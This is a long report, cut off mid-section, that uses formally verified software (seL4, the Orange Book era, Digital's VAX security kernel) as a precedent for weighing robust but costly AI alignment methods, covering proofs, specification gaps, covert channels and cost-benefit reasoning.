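# Formally verified software and provable security as precedents for robust but costly AI alignment methods

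## What robust and practical mean in computer security

Computer security is the practice of keeping systems working as their owners want while other people try to make them misbehave. Researchers have used mathematical proof for this for more than fifty years, and some of the results are in everyday use. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the seL4 kernel, a small operating-system core with a proof that its code matches its written description, runs in mass-produced electric cars. Most software has no such proof. Its makers release it and then repair holes as people find them, a cycle security engineers call penetrate and patch. Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser, applying a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, concludes that each contains thousands of faults. By his count, Linux alone has about ten critical exploits a year.

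Proofs of security exist, but most people do without them. In this report, a method is robust if its guarantee covers every attack or behaviour in a stated class, including those nobody has tried. It is practical if it works on the systems people want to use, at a cost they will pay. Proof is robust but has not been practical for most software. Patching is practical, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a whole class of attacks.

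People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, draw opposite lessons from this history. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that defences built against particular imagined attacks fail once something capable searches for a way around them, and applies this to advanced AI as well as hackers. Others focus on the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into lost performance, development effort and delay before release, and warns that companies in a highly competitive market can bear little of it. On this view, a method protects nobody if its tax is too high for developers to adopt it. Alignment researchers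 also dispute whether security is a fair comparison.

### Bugs, attackers and tests

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave in a way its author did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, for instance to read a secret or take over the machine. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they can do. For example, the attacker might be able to send messages over the network but not open the case and touch the chips.

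The word "secure" has no fixed meaning without a threat model. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, list three things it might mean: that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack open to someone with specified powers. Many academics lean towards the third meaning, but Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts assume the second. A method that is robust in the sense above can guarantee security only against specified powers, because someone has to state the class of attacks before a method can cover it.

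Suppose a server sets aside 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for incoming messages. Each message comes with a number n that gives its length, and a function copies n bytes into the buffer. If n is 65, the last byte is written to the memory just after the buffer. An attacker can send a long message whose extra bytes overwrite the address the program will jump to next, making the server run code the attacker has chosen. This is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest attacks on software. To prevent it, the programmer adds a check that discards the message if n is greater than 64.

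A tester now tries lengths of 0, 10, 64, 65 and 1,000. The function copies the first three messages correctly and discards the other two, so every test passes. But the function is still vulnerable, because the programmer stored n as a signed number, which can be negative. A message with a claimed length of −1 passes the check, since −1 is not greater than 64. The copying routine then reads the same bits as an unsigned number, which is more than four billion on a 32-bit machine, and writes far past the end of the buffer.

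The tests showed only that the function behaves properly on the five messages somebody tried. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 would have taken more than 10,000 years.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if the set of inputs is finite and small enough, one can try them all. This nearly applies here, because a computer could run the function on all four billion or so values of n. But there are about 10^154 possible 64-byte messages, and to conclude anything about those, the tester has to know that only the length matters and not the content. He can learn that only by reading the code. Dijkstra likewise concluded about his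 multiplier that nobody can convincingly demonstrate correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box.

Rare bugs matter in computer security because attackers search for the inputs that trigger them. In an example from MIRI's dialogue, a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the universe ended, yet somebody who understands the program may be able to construct one directly. An attacker may also send inputs that an honest customer never would, such as a message of length −1. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses logic to describe how security differs from bridge building. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that withstands every attack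 within the opponents' reach. A long run of failed attacks is evidence that a design meets this standard, but doesn't prove it.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a system meets its specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do. A first attempt at a specification for the buffer function might be that, for every message and every n, the function changes no memory outside the 64 bytes of the buffer.

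The proof has three cases. If n is greater than 64, the function discards the message and writes nothing. If n is between 0 and 64, it writes to positions 0 up to n − 1, all inside the buffer. If n is negative, the proof fails because the function still copies the message. The programmer has found the vulnerability without anyone having to think of the attack. Once he changes the check to discard negative lengths too, the proof holds for all messages, including those nobody has tested.

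To verify thousands of lines of code, people write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks every step. The result can be strong at that scale. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the kernel's proof rules out buffer overflows in the configurations it covers, provided its assumptions are true.

The proof also depends on certain tools and hardware. These belong to what security engineers call the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. After the proof, users no longer have to trust that the programmer wrote the buffer function carefully, but they still have to trust the processor, the proof checker and, unless somebody has checked it separately, the compiler that turns the function into machine instructions. Murray and van Oorschot make the point, quoting an earlier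 paper that van Oorschot co-wrote, that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. This helps anyone reviewing a large system because they know where to look.

The specification needs the same scrutiny, because a function that discards every message would satisfy the one above. So the programmer adds a clause requiring that, when n is between 0 and 64, the first n bytes of the buffer equal the message afterwards. Proving that the code satisfies both clauses for every possible input establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code does what its specification requires.

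Suppose one user sends a 60-byte message and the next user sends a 5-byte one. The function overwrites the first 5 bytes of the buffer and leaves the other 55 bytes of the earlier message. Another part of the server then sends the whole buffer back as a receipt, so the second user can read those 55 bytes. The proof is correct and the code meets its specification exactly, but the specification didn't require old data to be erased.

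This difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted is called the specification gap. Developers can narrow it by proving further properties of the specification itself, as seL4's developers did for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Heiser says they can never close it by proof, because people's expectations of a system are informal to begin with. Donald Knuth included a related warning with some code in 1977: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington lecture slides, 2014).

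### How a proved system can still fail

Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof alone cannot settle whether a running machine is secure, because a proof is a deduction about a formal model and the machine's security is an empirical matter. They sort the assumptions that connect the proof to the machine into constraints on how people deploy the system, expectations about the attacker, and hypotheses about the domain, such as hardware behaving as its manual describes. They separately discuss the gap between what a proof establishes and what users expect. If we regroup their cases by what goes wrong, each involves a false assumption, a wrong specification, or an attack outside the model.

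Rowhammer is their standard example of a false assumption. In formal models of computers, a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. On many real memory chips, an attacker can flip a cell without writing to it by accessing neighbouring cells often enough. The machine is then insecure, even though the theorem is still true of the model. In the buffer example, the proof might depend on n staying the same between the check and the copy. If another part of the program can change n in that moment, the overflow is possible again.

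The leaked receipt is an example of a wrong specification. Murray and van Oorschot give a similar example from secure messaging apps, where other researchers had found a gap between the security properties users might expect and those that had been formally proved.

Attacks outside the model use something the model can't represent. A model that contains memory but no clock can't represent an attacker who times the copy and infers the length of the message. The most instructive case in the paper concerns seL4. In November 2012 its developers finished a proof, which took 3.5 person-years, that the kernel could stop separated programs from passing information to each other through stored data. When they wrote it up, they cautioned that the proof might miss a piece of processor state that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. They imagined this happening if somebody made a mistake while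 moving the kernel to a new processor. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a leak on the processor the proof was for. The kernel was not clearing a small record that the chip keeps for coordinating access to memory, and one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The hardware model had left that record out because the kernel didn't use it.

These categories overlap. One could also describe Rowhammer as an attack outside the model, and seL4's leak as the false assumption that the hardware model was complete. The distinction still matters in practice because a careful customer can test a listed assumption against their own machines, whereas an omission from the model is much harder to spot, even for the people who built it. In seL4's case, they described the kind of flaw accurately but did not know they had one.

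### When a proof pays

None of this makes proof worthless, since testing and patching are open to the same three failures and to ordinary bugs besides. Whether proof is worth buying is a matter of cost. A proof pays when its cost is below the expected loss it prevents for whoever pays. In symbols, let C be the cost of the proof, p the chance of a serious breach without it, q the chance with it, and L the loss from a breach that falls on the buyer of the proof. The proof pays if

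C < (p − q) × L.

Here p is the chance under the best cheap alternative, usually testing and prompt patching, not the chance if nothing is done. The failures just described make q greater than zero.

Here is the rule with invented numbers. A company sells a product that handles payments, and a proof of its core would cost $3 million. Over the product's life, the chance of a serious breach is 20 percent without the proof and 4 percent with it, and a breach would do $50 million of damage. The proof prevents an expected loss of 0.16 × $50 million, or $8 million, so the company should buy it if it bears all of the damage.

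Now suppose the customers bear 90 percent of the loss, because the lost money is theirs and their contracts give them no claim on the company. The company's share falls to $5 million, and the expected loss it would avoid with a proof falls to $0.8 million. The proof still costs $3 million, so the company ships the product without one and patches it. A proof would have saved the customers $7.2 million in expected losses, but there are many of them, they can't easily tell a proved product from an unproved one, and none would pay for the proof alone. With these numbers, the proof saves the company money only if it bears more than 37.5 percent of the loss.

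Reuse can reverse this result. If ten such products share the same core, the proof costs $0.3 million per product, which is less than $0.8 million, so the company buys it even though its customers still bear most of the loss. The first correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, not counting reusable frameworks, and Heiser similarly argues that only a component many systems can reuse justifies that effort.

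The rule is much harder to apply with real numbers. C includes more than the salaries of the people who write the proof. seL4's proof about information flow requires users to switch off the kernel's mechanism for delivering interrupts, the signals by which devices ask for attention, and Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many users. They also describe a proof about WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, for which researchers added an extra message to the protocol so they could analyse it with standard techniques. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack or only made the proof easier, and anyone who adopted the change would incur the overhead either way.

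The benefit of a proof is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how much protection is left when one of its many assumptions turns out to be false. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that all of it is lost, but they know of no way to measure what remains, and they concede that nobody can offer a convincing cost-benefit analysis without one. Some buyers have other motives, such as meeting a government certification rule or limiting their liability, and for them a proof can be worth the money whether or not they trust it.

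That leaves the historical record as the best available evidence on when proof is worth its cost, though it supports some claims better than others. One finished system is enough to refute the claim that nobody can prove anything useful about real software. The costs and customers of several such systems suggest who buys a robust method and what had changed by the time they bought it. But the cases are few, and they are not a random sample, since people choose to verify systems that look small and stable enough to verify. We also can't observe how the same product would have fared without its proof.

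These results may not carry over to another field, because the conditions that made proof practical for a kernel may be missing there. The buffer function had a two-sentence specification and an attacker whose powers were easy to describe. Alignment researchers do not yet agree on the equivalents for their field. *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, attributes conflicts between rival ideals of alignment partly to differences in their threat models.

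## The US military's attempt to buy verified operating systems

From the 1940s onward the US military was the world's most important customer for computers, and from the early 1970s it also paid for much of the research on proving them secure. By the late 1990s this effort had produced a few designs with security proofs, but hardly anyone used them. This suggests that money and a real need are not enough to make a robust method practical.

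### Tiger teams and the Anderson report

The need came from time-sharing, which in the 1960s let several people use one computer at once. Before that, operators ran one job at a time and could lock the machine in a vault for secret work. On a time-shared machine, one person's secret data sat in the same memory as another person's program. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the first clear statement of the problem to a 1967 conference talk by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Peters told designers to treat every user's program as hostile. He thought a properly designed operating system would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra.

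The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it sometimes had to classify a mission. It wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one machine that people without security clearance could also use. According to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), an expert task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely. Lipner is an insider; *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) places him on the Air Force's expert panel in 1972 and, in the 1980s, among the leaders of the commercial project described below.

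Major Roger Schell of the Air Force commissioned that panel, and the consultant James Anderson headed it. The Air Force had already used tiger teams, groups assigned to break into a system by getting around its controls, and they had succeeded every time. The panel reported in October 1972 that patching the holes was difficult, expensive and probably futile. Schell had seen owners spend millions of dollars on repairs after one team broke in, and then the next team got in too. He also argued, much as Dijkstra had about testing, that a team's failure wouldn't prove a system secure, because the team might only have lacked skill or imagination.

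The panel proposed an $8 million research programme and estimated that the lack of secure shared machines cost the Air Force $100 million a year in inefficiency. If the estimate was right and the research worked, the savings would repay the research in about a month, excluding the price of the new machines.

### The security kernel and its two rules

Schell's alternative was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The panel wanted one that nothing could bypass or tamper with, and that was small enough for people to analyse completely. Its software part, called a security kernel, sits directly on the hardware, below the rest of the operating system, so that a fault higher up can't let anyone past its checks. A demonstration kernel built by MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the Air Force, had about 20 subroutines and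 1,000 instructions.

Somebody still had to say what the kernel should enforce. At MITRE, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out a mathematical model of military secrecy whose two main rules are easy to state with an example:

- No read up: a user with Secret clearance may read Secret and Confidential files, but not Top Secret ones.
- No write down: a program that is reading a Secret file may write to Secret and Top Secret files, but not to Confidential ones.

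The first rule copies what offices already did with paper, while the second deals with a danger that paper doesn't pose. Suppose an officer edits a Secret report with a text editor that an enemy has altered. While the officer types, the editor quietly copies the report into an unclassified file. The first rule allows every read because the officer has the clearance. Daniel Edwards of the NSA named such a program a Trojan horse. The no-write-down rule is robust against Trojan horses because it blocks the copy regardless of what the program was written to do, so nobody has to inspect every editor for hidden functions.

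Bell and LaPadula also proved their Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change of state follows the two rules and a third about permissions that users give one another, the system stays secure. A verifier can therefore check each kind of operation just once, such as opening a file, without checking every sequence in which users might combine them.

In 1979 Schell told Air Force readers that such a kernel was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of. This could be true of a real machine only if the kernel followed the model exactly and the model included every route by which information could travel.

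### Trusted subjects and covert channels

Even printing required an exception to the rules. The program that manages a printer queue has to read documents of every classification, so it needs Top Secret status. The no-write-down rule then forbids it to send anything to the queue for a Secret printer. Designers had to exempt it from the rule, and they called such exempt programs trusted subjects. Backup programs and network interfaces also needed exemptions. Verifiers then had to prove that each of these programs would behave correctly even under attack, so the trusted computing base was no longer just the small kernel.

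Covert channels were harder to deal with. These are ways of passing information that fall outside the model's definitions of reading and writing. MacKenzie and Pottinger give an example with two programs, one holding Top Secret data and one with no clearance, both of which can read the same unclassified file. The operating system prevents one program from changing a file while another is reading it. So the Top Secret program opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The other program tries to write to the file at agreed times and learns one bit from each success or failure, and neither program breaks a rule. A program can also signal through timing, for instance by keeping the processor busy until a chosen moment. The leak that Anna Lyons found in seL4 in 2012 was a channel of this general sort, though nobody had built it deliberately.

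Such channels are usually slow, but they can still leak short secrets such as encryption keys. At one bit per second, a 128-bit key would leak in about two minutes.

A theoretical analysis in 1976 found that no algorithm can certify the safety of every possible protection system, because the question is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Particular systems might still be certified. Developers could close many of the channels through which information leaked by giving each user a simulated private copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the machine badly for honest users. The team building a security kernel for IBM's System/370 computers settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths", which would limit how fast information could leak without guaranteeing that none did.

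Users had trouble too. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls ADEPT-50, an earlier system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War and whose mathematical model he had written. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file its author had opened in that session, and restricted it to people allowed to see all of those files. Authors found that they could not reopen a file they had just closed, or that no colleague could read it. Later, the Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell-LaPadula rules in a military message system, and Lipner describes the result as almost unusable. He adds that systems were unusable without exceptions to the model, but the exceptions undermined the model's soundness.

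### The Orange Book

Attempts to verify whole systems went slowly. In 1973 the research institute SRI began work on a Provably Secure Operating System. Seven years later SRI had written a 400-page specification but had proved little about the code, and the system's developers suggested that "Provably" in its name might be read as "Potentially". A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel but never finished.

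The Department of Defense did order one such system for real use, a military data network called Autodin II. In late 1976 the department chose a team that offered a security kernel and formal verification over a rival that proposed adding encryption to existing network technology. But the department's request had not adequately defined either term, and there was a court fight over what "formal specification" meant. The network gained its security certification two and a half years late. In 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to the encryption plan.

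By then Stephen Walker, who oversaw computer security at the Office of the Secretary of Defense, had changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria and grade the products that computer companies built to meet them, instead of commissioning special systems. A new centre inside the NSA published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, in August 1983. The lowest grade, D, meant minimal protection. The counts below come from Lipner's history and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

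| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records; no old data left in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, with no read up and no write down | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A machine-assisted proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

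Some vendors failed to reach even C2. IBM expected its RACF security product to reach that class, but evaluators gave it only a C1 in 1984. Discussion at the time focused on a flaw that let a new file contain data from a deleted one, the same fault as the leaked receipt in the buffer example. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the storage would slow the system too much. A competing product that cleared it received a C2.

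A1 required developers to write a formal specification of the system's design and use an approved tool to help prove that the design obeyed the security model. They did not have to prove that the program matched the specification, so an A1 system could contain a buffer overflow without contradicting its proof. The drafts included a class A2 that would have covered the source code, but the final version discussed it only as speculation about the future.

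The reason was that verification was slow. One of the few early projects completed was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. Its verifiers managed perhaps two to six lines per person per day, or roughly three to nine person-years for the whole program. Fewer than 200 people were trained to do such work.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the main proof tools, scorned proofs that stopped at the design. They wrote in 1985 that nobody should trust a program verified this way until somebody had shown that it implemented the design, and they called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof". They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI defended design proofs. He said that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that finding flaws in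 the design brought the most benefit for the effort. He also thought it unrealistic to prove everything, because vendors changed their products faster than anyone could verify them.

Neumann had the better argument about how to spend a small budget in 1985. But Boyer and Moore were right that the buyer did not receive a proof that the code matched its specification. seL4's developers completed that step about 25 years later.

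Even a design proof was laborious. The first product to earn an A1 was SCOMP, a secure communications processor from Honeywell. Verifying it took a very large effort. The tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, and people had to do much of the analysis by hand. The evaluation centre added to the difficulty by requiring toolmakers to convert their programs to run on Multics, the time-sharing system it used, when others were moving to stand-alone machines. The approved tools then became subject to export controls. Walker complained that the NSA was killing the technology it wanted to promote.

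Vendors also found it hard to predict how evaluators would apply the standard. The Orange Book relied on a vocabulary shared by people who had worked together for a decade, but the evaluators had to decide what its phrases meant for each product. In 1988 one contributor to the centre's online forum defined "security relevant" as whatever the evaluation community felt might be relevant. Evaluators insisted on design documents even for C2 products, and vendors hired contractors to write these documents, which their own engineers did not use.

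### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation made the most serious attempt to combine an A1 rating with a product that ordinary customers could use. It sold the VAX family of computers, most of which ran its VMS operating system, and began planning better security for them in 1979. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes the effort to meet every A1 requirement on commercial hardware, at acceptable speed, while running customers' existing software.

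Digital chose the design for its compatibility with VMS programs. On a conventional security kernel, those programs would have needed an extra layer that imitated VMS. Writing that layer would have cost about as much as writing VMS, and Digital would have had to copy every later change to VMS into it. The engineers judged this too expensive because they already considered the market for A1 systems limited.

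So they built a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. It only had to imitate a VAX processor, which is simpler than an operating system and changes less often. Each virtual VAX ran either VMS or Digital's version of Unix, with few modifications. The monitor applied the Bell-LaPadula rules to whole virtual machines and whole disks, and left individual files to the operating systems inside. An attacker who took complete control of one virtual machine could, at worst, affect only those that shared a disk with it.

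The VAX processor had four levels of privilege and VMS used all of them, but the kernel needed the highest level for itself. The engineers ran the top two levels of each virtual machine together on the processor's second level, and altered its microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) to hide this from VMS. This did not really weaken VMS's security, because any program on its second level could already move up to the first.

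Input and output were another difficulty. VAX programs controlled disks and printers by reading and writing special memory locations, and the kernel would have had to intercept every read and write. The engineers replaced these with a single call to the kernel for each input or output operation. They had to write new device drivers for both operating systems, which took a few engineer-years.

The team then moved its own work onto the kernel. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers wrote, compiled and documented software in virtual machines on one VAX 8800. Karger and colleagues report that the system responded fast enough for a group with strict deadlines, and they believed it was the first security kernel to support its own developers. They were judging their own system, but their daily use of it is better evidence than a demonstration, because a slow or unreliable system would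 have held up their work.

Their formal work consisted of a specification in a language called Ina Jo and proofs about that specification. For the code itself, they relied on careful engineering and physical security. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a description of the development machine, which was kept in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and had no connection to the company's network.

Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990, when the kernel was running and the NSA's centre was analysing its design. Lipner says it did so because the market was too small.

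### Why so few people bought

High development costs can explain why other companies never tried, but they explain Digital's decision less well, because it had already spent much of the money by 1990. IBM likewise built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to a consulting company founded by Walker instead of continuing to sell it. Companies that give up working systems presumably expect sales too low to cover even the remaining costs of evaluation and support.

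Slow evaluation and changing hardware helped keep sales low. Neumann remarked that by the time a system had its rating, the vendor was three or four versions ahead. The VAX kernel ran on five models, but differences in microcode and consoles prevented it from running on three others in the same range. Digital's engineers also expected the version with an imitation of VMS to fall under export controls. The finished kernel probably would have too, in which case Digital would have lost foreign customers.

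Most customers also had not asked for the product's compulsory no-read-up and no-write-down controls. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial buyers did not need these controls and would not use them. A better proof or a faster evaluation would not have given those buyers a reason to use them.

The government had expected vendors to start at C2 and work up to higher grades. Instead, a national policy in 1987 required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The government had stopped asking for the high-grade systems it had paid researchers to invent. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies could comply by buying what they would have bought anyway. The number of evaluations rose sharply, but no company began a new system aimed at B2 or above. It is hard to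 say whether the lower target caused the shortage of high-grade products or resulted from it. Lipner thinks the centre may have lowered its aim because there were so few to buy.

This could happen even if the need was real. The Anderson panel's $100 million a year was a loss to the Air Force as a whole, but the vendor paid for the kernel and the evaluation, and an individual office choosing a computer compared its price and features with those of ordinary machines. The panel had assumed that the government would issue specifications and suppliers would meet them. It said very little about an industry that sold to everybody and treated the government as one customer among many. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, likewise concludes that the government market was far too small to influence successful commercial vendors. Even national security agencies chose commercial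 technology for its functions and lower cost, despite repeated assessments that it harmed their security.

Participants disagree about whether the method was sound. Schell held that a kernel built to a mathematical model would make security more than a "game of wits" with attackers. Lipner concluded that the Orange Book had diverted researchers into dead ends, including formal models of mandatory access control. He objects mainly that the models described a kind of security few people wanted, which is a criticism of the specification rather than of proof.

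The record doesn't test Schell's technical claim very well, because there were only four A1 evaluations and the most usable kernel never reached customers. In the late 1990s independent researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. But nearly four in five Orange Book evaluations were at C2 or B1, which required no proofs, so this finding is stronger evidence against the grading system than against proof. In 2014 the US evaluation body announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. SCOMP was the only high-assurance system to survive, and an updated version was still on sale that year.

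## seL4: the proved operating-system kernel, its cost and its use

On 29 July 2009, a research group in Sydney finished proving that the C code of the seL4 operating-system kernel matched its specification, a step the Orange Book had never required. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation dates the proof's completion to the removal of the last "sorry", the word that users of the proof assistant Isabelle type to assume a theorem without proving it.

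The group called its kernel seL4 and based it on L4, a family of microkernels. Any kernel runs with the processor's full privileges, so a bug anywhere in it can do unlimited damage. Mainstream kernels nevertheless contain file systems, network code and device drivers. A microkernel leaves all of these to ordinary programs and keeps only the mechanisms that let programs share a machine safely. Heiser estimates that mainstream kernels are about a thousand times larger. In seL4, a program can access an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that identifies that one object and what the holder may do with it.

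Nearly everything published about seL4's costs and successes comes from the people who made it. Heiser helped to design the kernel and has chaired the seL4 Foundation, which looks after it. Gerwin Klein led the proof and is now chief scientist of Proofcraft, a company that sells verification work on seL4. The group released the code and proofs as open source in 2014, so outsiders can check the proof by running it through Isabelle again, but they can't check the effort figures in this way.

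### One kernel described three times

Klein, Heiser and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that the levels agree.

The abstract specification gives the result of every call that a program can make to the kernel, using mathematical objects such as sets and trees. Where several results would be acceptable, it allows all of them. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures. To produce it, the group wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated the prototype automatically into Isabelle. Programmers then used the prototype to write by hand the C code that runs on real machines, because Haskell was too slow and needs supporting software much bigger than the kernel. The proof is about this C code, so it doesn't assume that the programmers translated the prototype correctly.

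The scheduler, for example, decides which thread the processor runs next. A thread is a separate strand of work in a running program. Suppose a radio thread with priority 200 and a logging thread with priority 100 are both ready to run, while a motor thread with priority 250 is waiting for a message.

- **Abstract specification:** choose any ready thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The scheduler may pick the radio, the logger or idle.
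- **Executable specification:** keep a queue of threads for each priority, search from the highest priority down and take the first thread that is ready. Threads of equal priority take turns. The scheduler must pick the radio.
- **C code:** do the same search, with the queues stored as linked lists of memory addresses. The scheduler picks the radio if the code handles every address correctly.

To connect two levels, the group proved a refinement theorem, which states that everything the detailed version can do is allowed by the more abstract one. The usual way to prove this is one step at a time. Let R(a, c) mean that the abstract state a and the detailed state c describe the same situation. The verifiers then show, for every operation of the kernel, that

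if R(a, c) and the detailed version can move from c to c′, then the abstract version can move from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′).

If the two versions start in matching states, they still match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. In the example, the executable specification picks the radio, which is one of the three choices the abstract specification allows, so an abstract step matches it. If the search did not check whether a thread was ready, it could pick the motor, and the proof would fail at that step because no abstract step matches that choice.

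The queues also duplicate information already held in each thread's record, and the copies must agree. The verifiers therefore need invariants, which are statements that remain true after every kernel operation. An invariant for the queues might be that every ready thread is in one of them and that each link in a list points to the right neighbour. Klein and colleagues proved about 80 invariants of the executable specification.

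They proved two refinement theorems. One shows that the executable specification refines the abstract specification.

The other, called the code proof here, shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Together with the first, called the design proof, it implies that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows.

The abstract specification leaves some scheduling choices open. A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy its rule, so a user who wants to know that the radio will ever run has to read the executable specification too. Open choices can also leak secrets. The abstract specification would allow a scheduler to run the radio whenever a secret bit is 1 and the logger whenever it is 0, and anyone who watched the sequence would learn the secret. Klein and colleagues warned that not all security properties carry over from the abstract model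 to the code, and that the model might be too imprecise for covert channels. The developers had to replace the open choices with definite ones before they could prove confidentiality in 2012.

Other properties followed from the two theorems without extra work. Every kernel call finishes, and the kernel never follows a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing), never frees memory still in use, and answers malformed requests with an error message. These guarantees all depend on the proof's assumptions.

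### What the developers assumed

In 2009 the developers assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the kernel's start-up code were correct. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, but Klein and colleagues claimed only that the proof took 7,500 of them "out of the equation", because it did not cover the start-up code.

| Assumed correct in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
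| C compiler and linker | No longer assumed on 32-bit Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors |
| Assembly code | Still assumed |
| Start-up code | Still assumed |
| Management of caches and address translation | Still assumed |
| Hardware | Still assumed |

The compiler was the largest item removed. GCC, which the developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and C is ambiguous enough that the same line can have one meaning in the proof and another in the compiled code. The developers built a tool that proves the machine code GCC produces for seL4 does what the C proof assumed, rather than switch to CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, lists this result in *The seL4 verification project* for the two processor families in the table. It adds that the result applies only at moderate levels of optimisation, in which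 the compiler rewrites code to make it faster.

Compiler faults do occur in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a fix for a case where GCC 14.2 mistranslated a call that programs use to give up the processor.

The proof still leaves out the code closest to the hardware, which people review by hand. The seL4 Foundation also lists direct memory access as a gap. This lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor, so a badly configured device could overwrite the kernel despite the proof. The model does not cover timing at all. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work, still in progress in June, to verify protection against timing leaks.

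Guarantees can also lapse. The developers once calculated upper limits on how long each kernel operation could take on an Arm processor, which matters for machines that must react within milliseconds. According to Heiser, this analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The developers have since redone it for RISC-V processors with open designs.

### Designing the kernel around the proof

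The kernel's designers and verifiers worked together from the start. Both groups worked from a Haskell prototype, which could run programs and which the verifiers could import into Isabelle. When a feature made the proof too hard, the designers could change the feature.

Concurrency was the greatest difficulty, because verifiers have to consider every possible order of simultaneous events. The designers removed nearly all of it by verifying only a single-core version and switching off interrupts while the kernel was running. Switching off interrupts is acceptable only if kernel calls are short, but destroying a large object can take a long time. They therefore added a few points at which the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt and, if there is one, abandons the operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again.

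The designers also moved memory management out of the kernel. At start-up, seL4 hands all free memory to the first user program, which divides it. To create a thread, a program has to supply the memory for the kernel's record of it. The kernel therefore can't run out of memory, and one program can't exhaust another's share by making requests. This helped simplify the kernel, but somebody still has to write the program that divides the memory, and other programs have to rely on it.

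seL4's developers gave up little speed, although earlier security kernels had a reputation for being slow. Klein and colleagues report performance comparable to that of other fast L4 kernels, and Heiser describes seL4 as the benchmark for the field. The main drawbacks were the effort of developing seL4 and the work it left to users.

### The bugs they found

During the design proof, seL4's developers made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half corrected bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input to the kernel, and the rest made the proof easier.

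Testing and ordinary use had found 16 defects in the C code before the code proof began. The proof exposed another 144. None of these was a flaw in an algorithm, since the design proof had already dealt with those. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the executable specification or changes that somebody had forgotten to copy across. For example, the interrupt hardware returned 255 when no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for 0. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

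So testing had found a tenth of the 160 known defects. This understates what testing can do, because the group knew a proof was coming and had less reason to test exhaustively. But unlike most commercial software, the kernel was small, and experts wrote its C code from a precise design they had already proved.

### What the proof cost

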